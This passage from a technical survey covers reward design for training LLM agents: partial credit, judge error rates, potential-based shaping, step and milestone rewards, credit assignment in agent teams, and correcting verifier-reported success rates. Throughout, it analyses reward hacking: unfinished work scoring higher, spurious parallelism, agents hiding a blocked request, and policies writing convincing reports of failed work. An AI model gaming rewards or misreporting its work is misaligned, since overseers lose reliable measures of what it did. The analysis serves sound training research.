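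The comparison of rewards used groups of eight rewrites. "Useful groups" are those in which the rewrites' scores differed before training. The last column shows the share of test questions for which one of the top three search results contained the answer after training.

| Reward | Useful groups | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
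| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search reward broke enough ties to make over six times as many groups useful, but the trained model did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric made only slightly more groups useful but gained about two points, so what the reward measured mattered as well as how finely it graded. Two judges not used in training also preferred the answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches.

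The experiment provides only limited evidence about hard tasks. Only about 18% of the groups failed completely under the found-or-not-found reward, so most of the ties must have been groups in which every rewrite succeeded. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions from a public dataset, not on financial documents, so the results also don't show that the rubric captured financial expertise.

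### When the fraction favors never finishing

Partial credit can also give a policy more reward for leaving a task unfinished. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted requirements. One strategy always meets the same six, while another meets all ten half the time and none the rest of the time. The first strategy earns more on average (0.6 against 0.5), even though it never finishes the task.

| Scoring method | Always meets six | Finishes half the time |
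|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted fraction | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fraction with a completion bonus | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the weighted fraction, training would favor the strategy that never finishes. The completion bonus reverses this, but only because the second strategy succeeds so often. If b is the share of the score reserved for completion, a strategy that finishes with probability p and otherwise scores nothing has an average score of p. A strategy that always earns the fraction f has an average of (1 − b)f. Finishing therefore pays only if:

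p > (1 − b)f

With half the score reserved for completion and f = 0.6, the agent has to finish more than 30% of the time. On a hard task where it finishes 10% of the time, the completion bonus would have to make up more than 83% of the score. That would leave little room for partial credit on hard tasks, where developers need it most.

An agent gains by stopping early only when trying to finish puts points at risk. If it can earn six points and then attempt the other four without losing any, a fractional score rewards it for trying. In the refund task, though, trying to issue the refund risks paying the wrong customer, and the agent can avoid that risk by writing only the email. Requiring the refund for any credit removes the reward for stopping there.

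### How judge errors add up

A completion requirement also becomes stricter as a rubric gets longer, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects each met criterion 3% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that a perfect attempt passes all 100 criteria is:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

All-or-nothing scoring would therefore give a perfect attempt zero about 95% of the time. The weighted fraction would give it about 0.97 on average, and usually between 0.94 and 1. With three required conditions, the attempt would lose all its credit about 9% of the time.

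A completion bonus also adds noise. In a group of eight perfect attempts, at least one gets the bonus about a third of the time. If exactly one does, its advantage is about +2.6 and the others' advantages are negative, even though all eight are equally good.

If an attempt must meet all 100 criteria to pass, a perfect attempt will pass 90% of the time only if the judge wrongly rejects no more than about one met criterion in 1,000. Gandalf, the office-work verifier, wrongly rejected about 7% of met criteria with Gemini 3 Flash as its judge. At that rate, a perfect attempt would pass less than once in 1,000 tries if errors were independent. Real errors often occur together, for example when a judge overlooks a whole file, so the true chance may be higher.

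Developers can lower the pass mark instead. If 95 of the 100 criteria are enough, a judge with a 3% error rate passes a perfect attempt about 92% of the time. But an attempt with five real faults can also pass, so a lower pass mark works best with a few required conditions that a program can check reliably.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer can reward progress during the attempt as well as the final result. A simple version could add 0.1 each time the agent opens the right order, but the agent could then earn more by repeatedly opening and closing that order than by issuing the refund. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in circles to keep collecting rewards for progress.

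Giving each bonus only once stops such loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which attempts score best. Bonuses for every step are worse because they can favor longer attempts or delay the end of the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state of the environment that estimates how close it is to the goal. When an action changes the state from s to s′, the agent gets this extra reward:

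F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in the potential Φ. This method, *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged even if Φ is a poor estimate of progress. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowing more about the environment, a developer can't be sure that any other kind of extra reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

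If attempts have an end, the potential must also be zero in every final state (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). The table shows why, using a refund attempt with γ = 1 and a starting potential of zero.

| Event | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the order and the policy | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| It issues the refund | 0.7 | +0.5 |
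| It fills in the spreadsheet | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| It sends the email and stops | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | 0 |

An agent that stops right after the refund gets +0.2, +0.5 and −0.7, which also add up to zero. The extra rewards give earlier feedback on each step but can't make one complete attempt score higher than another. An agent also gains nothing by going back and forth between two states, because returning cancels the reward it got for moving.

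For the same reason, this kind of shaping can't rank eight failed attempts when GRPO uses one total score per attempt. Every attempt starts from the same state and gets the same extra total, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help methods that assign credit to individual steps, such as PPO.

Partial credit leaves out the final subtraction, so an agent that stops after the refund keeps its 0.7. This breaks the tie but gives up the guarantee. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) does this deliberately, measuring progress by how closely a failed attempt matches a reference trajectory. *Tev* (2026) also gives up the guarantee but scores every successful attempt higher than every failed one. This safeguard is useful but doesn't prevent the problem with the two strategies above. A full success scores 1 and the unfinished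 attempt 0.6, yet the strategy that never finishes still has the higher average.

### Rewards for steps and milestones

The Universal Verifier's process reward covers a whole attempt. Step rewards instead score each action, and milestone rewards mark progress at particular points. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds another type that also scores groups of related actions, because a click's purpose may be clear only from the clicks around it.

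*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone screen helps complete the task. Human annotators marked about 52,000 actions as right or wrong, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for the marks. The paper then used PPO to train the policy, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, rewarding each step based on the judge's verdict and a check of the action's format.

The policy did better when the judge was trained on more accurate marks. In a separate test, the policy proposed three actions at each step and the judge chose one. The policy succeeded on 33.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, with a judge trained on GPT-4o's marks, and on 36.2% with one trained on human marks. A sample check found that the GPT-4o marks were 86% accurate and the human marks 98%.

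The training reward contains no term for finishing the task, so it depends on the judge detecting when one more reasonable-looking action is useless. Half of the marked actions came from AndroidWorld, which makes the test less independent.

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract a list of milestones, such as clicking the search button, from a successful attempt. A program compares a description of each action with the next milestone and counts the milestone as reached if the two are similar enough. The language model updates the list when the policy finds a better route, because a fixed list can penalize a shortcut.

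In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone get a bonus. In a failed attempt that reaches k of K milestones, every step gets k/K, and the steps that reach a milestone also get a bonus. Removing the k/K reward from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change tested. Adding it to successful attempts also hurt performance.

The two studies give these success rates on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks:

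| Study | Before training | Outcome reward | Step reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | 32.8% | 37.0% | 40.5% | – |
| Adaptive Milestone Reward | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |

Step rewards did better than outcome rewards in one study and worse in the other. Differences in the step judges' accuracy or in the policies could explain this. The matching starting scores are a coincidence, since Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for which GUI-Shepherd reports an untrained score of only 22.0%.

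The gains also amount to only a few tasks. The step reward leads by four tasks in GUI-Shepherd, and the milestone reward leads the outcome reward by five. On the hardest tasks, Zheng and colleagues report success rates of 19.0% with milestones and 9.5% with outcome rewards, apparently four tasks against two. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeated their training of a computer-use agent and found large differences between runs. They estimate that with similar variation, about a third of single-run improvements of the size usually published would have the wrong sign.

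Taking milestones from successful attempts also means that a task has no milestones until the policy has solved it once, so tasks it never solves get no partial credit. Developers can write the milestones themselves, and fixed human-written milestones raised the same policy to 41.4%, but this takes work for every task.

Scoring an agent on subgoals can also give a different score from checking only its final results. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used judges to check more than 2,800 subgoals in over 300 computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. One possible reason is that agents sometimes reach the right result without meeting every subgoal.

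*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write three criteria for each step of a task and score the agent's action on each from −1 to 1. The step's reward is the average of the three scores. Suppose an agent has to find the founding date of the university where a certain professor worked. One criterion for an early search might be that it targets the right person, and one for the final answer might be that the search results support it. An outcome reward would give a lucky guess the same score as an answer reached by identifying the university and then looking up the date.

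The scoring model keeps learning along with the policy. Its training penalizes the squared difference between the sum of the step scores and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − outcome)²

This keeps the sum of the step scores close to the real result, so an agent can't easily earn a high reward for good-looking steps that end in a wrong answer. But it doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the steps. If an agent reaches a correct answer in three steps, scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 add up to the same total as 0, 0 and 1, so the model has to learn a sensible division from its initial examples and from patterns across many attempts. The same ambiguity arises when several agents share one score.

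Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of questions that require several searches. The table shows the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered exactly correctly. Where they tested several methods of one type, the table shows the best result.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 63.4% | 26.0% |
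| One rubric score per attempt | 38.0% | 61.4% | 26.6% |
| Step scores without a rubric | 38.6% | 62.0% | 25.8% |
| ARCO | 42.8% | 65.2% | 27.4% |

ARCO did best on all three, but its lead over outcome rewards was only seven to nine questions out of 500. Its criteria seemed to help. The HotpotQA score fell to 39.8% when the model scored steps without writing criteria, and to 38.0% when every step had the same three criteria. These tasks allowed at most three or six searches and had short, known answers, so they are much easier to score than office work with hundreds of steps.

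## Rewarding agents that work in teams

Just as ARCO can credit the wrong step, a score for a whole team can reward one agent for another's work.

Consider a team with a searcher that collects facts, a writer that turns them into a report and a checker that corrects the draft. The task is to report how much kettle sales rose last year, and the right answer is 12%. The verifier gives the team R = 1 if the report has the right figure and 0 if it doesn't. It scores both of these attempts correctly:

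- **Successful attempt:** The searcher passes on a false figure of 21% from a blog, and the writer copies it. The checker looks up the official figure and corrects the report.
- **Failed attempt:** The searcher finds the official figure, but the writer mistypes it as 21%. The checker approves the report without looking anything up.

If every agent gets the team's score, training reinforces the searcher's false figure and discourages the correct one.

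### Ways to divide the credit

With a shared reward, each agent i gets rᵢ = R. With role rewards, it gets rᵢ = qᵢ, where qᵢ is the score of its own work on a rubric for its role. A counterfactual reward is the difference that the agent made:

rᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ

Here R₋ᵢ is the team's score when agent i is missing and the others stay the same. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) attributes this idea to "difference rewards" from 2001, which replaced one agent's action with a fixed default.

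The writer needs such a default because without a writer there is no report to score. In the table, the default is a standard writer that copies the searcher's figure. If the searcher is missing, the writer leaves a blank, and only the careful checker in the successful attempt fills it in.

| Agent's work | Shared reward | Role reward | Counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: searcher passes on a false figure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
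| Success: writer copies it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success: checker corrects it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure: searcher finds the right figure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure: writer mistypes it | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Failure: checker approves the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual reward identifies the checker that saved the first report and the writer that spoiled the second. But it gives the careless checker the same zero as the good searcher, because removing either one leaves the report wrong. When scores run from 0 to 1, no agent in an attempt that scores 0 can get a positive counterfactual reward, however good its work was.

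Role rewards credit a good searcher, but they depend on the rubrics and the judge. A searcher's rubric might reward finding ten sources when the writer needs only one. A developer can mix the team score R with each agent's role score qᵢ, for example as rᵢ = 0.5R + 0.5qᵢ, so that agents still gain from the team's success. Comparing searchers only with other searchers also helps. If checkers usually score 0.9 on an easy rubric and searchers 0.4 on a hard one, comparing both with a common average makes nearly every checker look good.

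The shared reward works better over many attempts than the table suggests. False figures lower the team's success rate, so training eventually discourages them, but this can take many attempts. If the success rate is 60% with good notes and 50% with bad ones, it takes about 200 attempts with each to tell the difference clearly from chance. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) nevertheless gives a lead agent and its subagents the same advantage, on the grounds that more complex schemes may lead to reward hacking.

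### What the extra runs cost

For each attempt, the counterfactual method needs three more versions of the report. Removing the searcher means rerunning the writer and the checker. Substituting the standard writer means running that writer and then the checker. Removing the checker takes no new agent turns, because the verifier only has to score the existing draft. This adds four agent turns to the original three, so a GRPO group of eight attempts needs 24 extra versions and 32 extra turns. Shared rewards need no extra work, and role rewards need 24 judgments but no new runs.

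Removing one agent at a time can miss shared contributions. If two searchers find the same figure, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds to every possible combination of the others. But it needs up to seven extra versions of each attempt for three agents and up to 1,023 for ten, whereas removing one agent at a time needs three and ten. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time because this takes less computation.

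Chance can also distort the comparison. Suppose again that good notes raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. If a developer compares one run with the notes and one independent run without them, the difference is +1 in 30% of cases and −1, which wrongly suggests that the notes did harm, in 20%. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random numbers in both runs, so that luck affects them equally. If the notes never do harm, the difference is ideally +1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest.

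A developer can have a language model estimate what would have happened without a given agent, rather than rerun the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit methods, recommends labeling these estimates as proxies unless someone has checked them against real reruns. *The Trace Is the State* instead runs the task on from every alternative message until the final reward.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) compares alternatives without removing any agents. A planner proposes several ways to split a task and, for each split, several plans for how the agents should work together. With four splits and four plans for each, the team runs 16 times. Comparing the scores within one split shows which plan is best, and their average shows how good the split is. This gives separate credit for the planner's two decisions, but not for each agent's work.

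### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a commercial system that avoids part of the problem. In this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, an *orchestrator* splits a task among subagents that work in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents came from earlier checkpoints of the model, and their weights stayed frozen during this training. The orchestrator treated their reports like any other tool result.

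Moonshot said it froze the subagents because training everything together can be unstable and a team score doesn't show which subagents did well. Freezing them prevents a lucky success from reinforcing a subagent's bad report, but it also prevents the subagents from improving.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

R = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because early in training it tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and added r_finish, which rewards completed subtasks, to prevent it. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the task.

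An orchestrator could still collect both extra rewards by assigning subtasks that are too easy to fail, such as asking each of 50 subagents for the title of one web page. The table uses invented scores and sets both weights to 0.2 early in training.

| Attempt | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Early reward | Reward with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful split, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
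| No subagents, right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 trivial subtasks, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Useful split with some unfinished subtasks, wrong answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| No subagents, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a task too hard for the orchestrator, the trivial subtasks earn the highest reward. Unlike the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, these extra rewards can change which policy is best. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced both weights to zero, so that by the end only the result counted. This removes the incentive to create useless subagents, but later training still has to undo the habit if the orchestrator has learned it.

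Moonshot also limited *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps. Dividing the same work evenly among the three subagents lowers the count to 21. Adding 50 one-step subagents to the uneven split leaves the count at 41, so the limit encourages balanced splits but doesn't penalize useless subagents.

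On searches for many items at once, the swarm achieved an F1 score of 79.0% for the items found, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times as fast. These results support the system as a whole but don't show how much each reward term contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) adds that outsiders can't reproduce the full training setup from what Moonshot has published. K2.5 was the only commercial system in the survey whose developer had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

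Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* covers a newer version that runs on Kimi K3 with up to 300 subagents. The page still describes keeping the subagents frozen and rewarding the result, parallel work and completed subtasks.

### Training the subagents as well

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the main agent and its subagents together, using a method called LEAD-RL. The team gets a reward only for a correct final answer. A judge then labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determines whether that subagent shares the team's advantage.

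| Label | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Shares the positive advantage | 0 |
| Neutral | Shares the positive advantage | Shares the negative advantage |
| Harmful | 0 | Shares the negative advantage |

In the kettle example, the searcher would get 0 both for the false figure in the successful attempt and for the right figure in the failed one. The method only removes undeserved credit, so a subagent can't earn a reward from the judge when the team fails.

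The judge receives the question, the correct answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and search results. It isn't given the team's final answer or told whether that answer was correct. If its confidence in a "helpful" or "harmful" label is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

Wu and colleagues compared training methods on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. All three reinforcement learning runs started from the model in the first row.

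| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared advantage | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

The shared advantage made helpful reports less common and harmful ones slightly more common, as one would expect if subagents often got credit for the wrong work. LEAD-RL reversed both changes. However, the judge that labeled the reports in training also produced these percentages, so the subagents may partly have learned to write reports that this judge rates well. The fall in critical steps is harder to explain this way, since the reward didn't include them.

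LEAD-RL is only one point more accurate than the starting model, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for frozen subagents doesn't show that Moonshot's method fails, because the version tested had no extra rewards for parallel work. The judge also needs the correct answer, which exists for a BrowseComp question but not for a market study.

### Finding the agent to blame

A model can also read a failed run and name the agent or step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined this task and introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed multi-agent runs.

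Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AgentRx* on 170 failed runs, including 44 Magentic-One runs from the Who&When dataset. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and run code. Human annotators marked the first failure from which each run never recovered, which took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run.

AgentRx generates rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself, then checks every step against them. In one run, a tool returned a list of T-shirts and the agent told the customer that 11 were available, so AgentRx recounted the list. A judge then receives the violations and decides which step caused the failure.

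The table shows how often the judge named the exact step, alone and with AgentRx. All results come from GPT-5, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better.

| Failed runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service, one agent | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents, several agents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, several agents | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
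| Mixed tasks from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

These AgentRx scores are the best of several versions tested on the same runs, so they may be somewhat too high. Accuracy is good only on the cloud incidents, where the judge has about three steps to choose from. On the Magentic-One runs, AgentRx missed the right step by an average of 14 steps.

Naming the agent is easier. On the Magentic-One runs, AgentRx was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a modified version of the Who&When method. On the cloud incidents, AgentRx was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the modified Who&When method, so a method that works on one team may fail on another.

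### Blame as a reward

Suppose a developer penalizes whichever agent AgentRx identifies as being at fault. With three agents and 71% accuracy, the agent actually at fault gets 71% of the penalties and each of the others gets about 14%, if the errors fall evenly. These penalties are noisy, but over many runs they still favor the right changes. Penalizing single steps is much riskier, because at 36% accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the penalties in the Magentic-One runs would go to the wrong step.

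The errors also don't seem to be evenly distributed. In one run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx focused instead on step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request, because that failure was easier to see. A reward with the same flaw would penalize agents late in the process for errors made earlier. Those agents could then avoid penalties by hiding symptoms, such as by not reporting a block.

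Blaming a failed run on one error is often too simple. Annotators found 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of the runs had at least two. They also disagreed with some of the original Who&When labels. In one run, the label marked a step as the cause of failure, but the orchestrator recovered from it by switching to another agent, and the error that caused the failure came later.

At this accuracy, using blame to withhold credit, as LEAD-RL does, is safer than using it to penalize subagents. If a judge wrongly calls a good report harmful after a success, LEAD-RL gives the subagent an advantage of 0 instead of a positive one, whereas a direct penalty would train the subagent to stop writing good reports.

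## Human review and measuring a verifier's errors

Most measured error rates for judges come from people reviewing a sample of attempts and deciding what actually happened. People are too slow to supply the rewards themselves, so developers reserve human review for a few jobs where judgment matters most.

### Where people are needed

| Job | Example from the refund task | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write or approve the criteria | The email must not promise anything the shop doesn't offer | Before training |
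| Label a test set for the verifier | Decide which of 100 attempts really succeeded | Before training, and again as the policy changes |
| Settle disagreements | Decide whether an unrequested note on order 1042 counts as damage | When two labelers, or a labeler and the verifier, disagree |
| Audit samples | Read some of the latest high-scoring attempts | During training |

These jobs can require a lot of expertise. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks, and its experts had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task then received an average of five human reviews.

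### The cost of scoring every attempt

Even a small training run produces too many attempts for people to score. In *Rate or Fate?*, a 3-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of 10,239 programming problems, twice over, or 163,824 in total. The table estimates the cost of having people score that many attempts at office work. The wages and the five-minute scoring time are assumptions, and a working year is 2,080 hours. The one-hour scoring time is based on GDPval, where experts took over an hour on average to compare deliverables.

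| Work to score | Time per attempt | Wage | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 minutes | $25 an hour | 6.6 working years | $341,000 |
| Professional deliverables | 1 hour | $60 an hour | 79 working years | $9.8 million |

Delay may be a bigger obstacle to human scoring than money, because the policy can't update until the scores arrive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps with 256 attempts per step. If 256 experts each spent an hour scoring one attempt per step, the scoring would take 500 working hours, or about three months.

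### GDPval's expert comparisons

GDPval's main measure is how often experts prefer a model's work to a human professional's. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which is about a year's work for one person.

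The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Each grade is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's grade and A the automated one, their agreement is:

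agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the difference is more significant than it looks.

The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which may reflect a bias toward its own style. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. For example, it had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sounds other than speech poorly.

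### Human agreement as a limit

A simple calculation shows how far disagreement among experts limits a verifier's measured accuracy. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently gets it right with probability a. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 70.8% between experts implies that each is right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect grader would agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement implies that it is right about 74% of the time. It is therefore about 8 points less accurate than an expert, although the agreement rates differ by only 5 points.

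A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, so it would be a better standard for testing a verifier. But if experts disagree because they value different things, a majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but someone also has to decide whether each answer meets them. For medical rubrics in general, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The study compared the judge with a panel of leading models, not physicians, so it couldn't detect mistakes the panel and the judge shared.

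If a judge changes its verdict when asked again, its agreement with anyone else is also limited. *RAR^2* (2026) collects several verdicts on each criterion, estimates how reliable those verdicts are, and drops criteria with unreliable verdicts from the reward. On HealthBench and two other benchmarks, this brought the reward closer to human experts' assessments and produced better policies.

### Mistakes people make

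Reviewers get tired, especially when they read hundreds of similar attempts. A developer can check for this by mixing in attempts with known verdicts and comparing a reviewer's accuracy on them early and late in the day.

Reviewers can also mistake convincing work for correct work. The specialists in *DeepFact* missed errors planted in research reports. Checking a polished report takes longer than reading it, so a reviewer with limited time may judge it by how competent it seems.

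Seeing a verifier's verdict helped those specialists more often than it misled them. But when reviewers are measuring the verifier, even a little deference makes it look more accurate than it is. If a verifier is wrong on 20% of attempts and reviewers accept 30% of those mistakes, it appears to be wrong on only 14%. This may partly explain why the Universal Verifier's measured accuracy rose after annotators saw its verdicts.

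Developers can reduce this problem by recording each reviewer's label before showing the verdict, then asking the reviewer to look again and reporting both results. For GDPval, OpenAI used models to screen new tasks for errors but told the experts to treat the models' comments as suggestions.

### Correcting a reported success rate

Once people have labeled a sample, a developer can correct the success rate that the verifier reports. Let t be the share of true successes that the verifier accepts, f the share of failures it accepts, and s the true success rate. The reported rate p includes both kinds of accepted attempt:

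p = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Solving for s gives:

s = (p − f) / (t − f)

If the verifier accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures, a reported success rate of 45% means a true success rate of (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier would accept 400 of the 500 successes and 50 of the 500 failures. Rogan and Gladen proposed this formula for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

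The result is uncertain because t and f come from a small sample. If people label m₁ successes and m₀ failures, and the verifier has scored so many attempts that p is almost exact, the variance is approximately:

variance = [s² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

With 50 labeled successes and 50 labeled failures, the variance is 0.00255, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

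Simply counting the successes in 100 randomly chosen attempts would give an equally wide interval. A better method combines the two:

estimate = success rate in the labeled sample + λ × (p − the verifier's rate on the same sample)

If the verifier accepted unusually few attempts in the sample, those attempts were probably worse than average, so the second term raises the estimate. The developer chooses λ to minimize the variance. The table compares the 95% margins, in percentage points, for 100 labels on randomly chosen attempts by the current policy.

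| True success rate | Verifier reports | Correction formula | Labels alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | ±9 | ±6 | ±5 |
| 50% | 45% | ±10 | ±10 | ±7 |
| 80% | 66% | ±11 | ±8 | ±6 |

The verifier overstates the success rate of weak policies and understates that of strong ones. When the true rate rises by 70 points, the reported rate rises by only 49.

The correction formula is less precise than the combined estimate, but Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labeled attempts and the new ones have different success rates, provided that t and f stay the same. A developer could then label one sample and use it throughout training. When every comparison needs fresh labels anyway, the formula beats labels alone only if the verifier is accurate enough. At a true success rate of 50%, the verifier has to be right on more than about 85% of both successes and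 failures. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough at any success rate.

### When the error rates change

The assumption that t and f stay the same often fails. Suppose the policy learns to write more convincing reports of failed work, so that the verifier accepts 20% of failures instead of 10%. If the true success rate stays at 50%, the reported rate rises from 45% to 50%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimated true rate of 57%. The developer sees a seven-point gain even though the policy hasn't improved.

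Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind between two models' answers to exam questions. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, t − f was 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models in biology, the corrected comparison confidently favored the wrong model. A small t − f makes such mistakes worse because the formula divides by it.

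A verifier's error rates can also depend on the strength of the model it checks and the difficulty of the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them got stronger. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training.

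### What random errors do to training

A successful attempt has an expected score of t and a failed one has an expected score of f, so the verifier separates them by t − f on average. This difference equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and it largely determines whether training works when errors are random. A perfect verifier has a difference of 1, so a value of 0.7 is a 30% reduction. If the difference is negative, failures score higher on average, so training makes them more likely.

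GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In a large group, the expected difference between the advantages of a good and a bad attempt is:

(t − f) / √(p(1 − p))

With the example verifier, this value is 1.41 when half the attempts succeed, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. When 10% succeed, it is 1.86 instead of 3.33. The verifier therefore keeps 70% of the signal on the easier task but only 56% on the harder one.

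*Rate or Fate?* tested this by randomly changing the results of programming tests during training. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
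| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accepting failures did more harm than rejecting successes, even with the same t − f.

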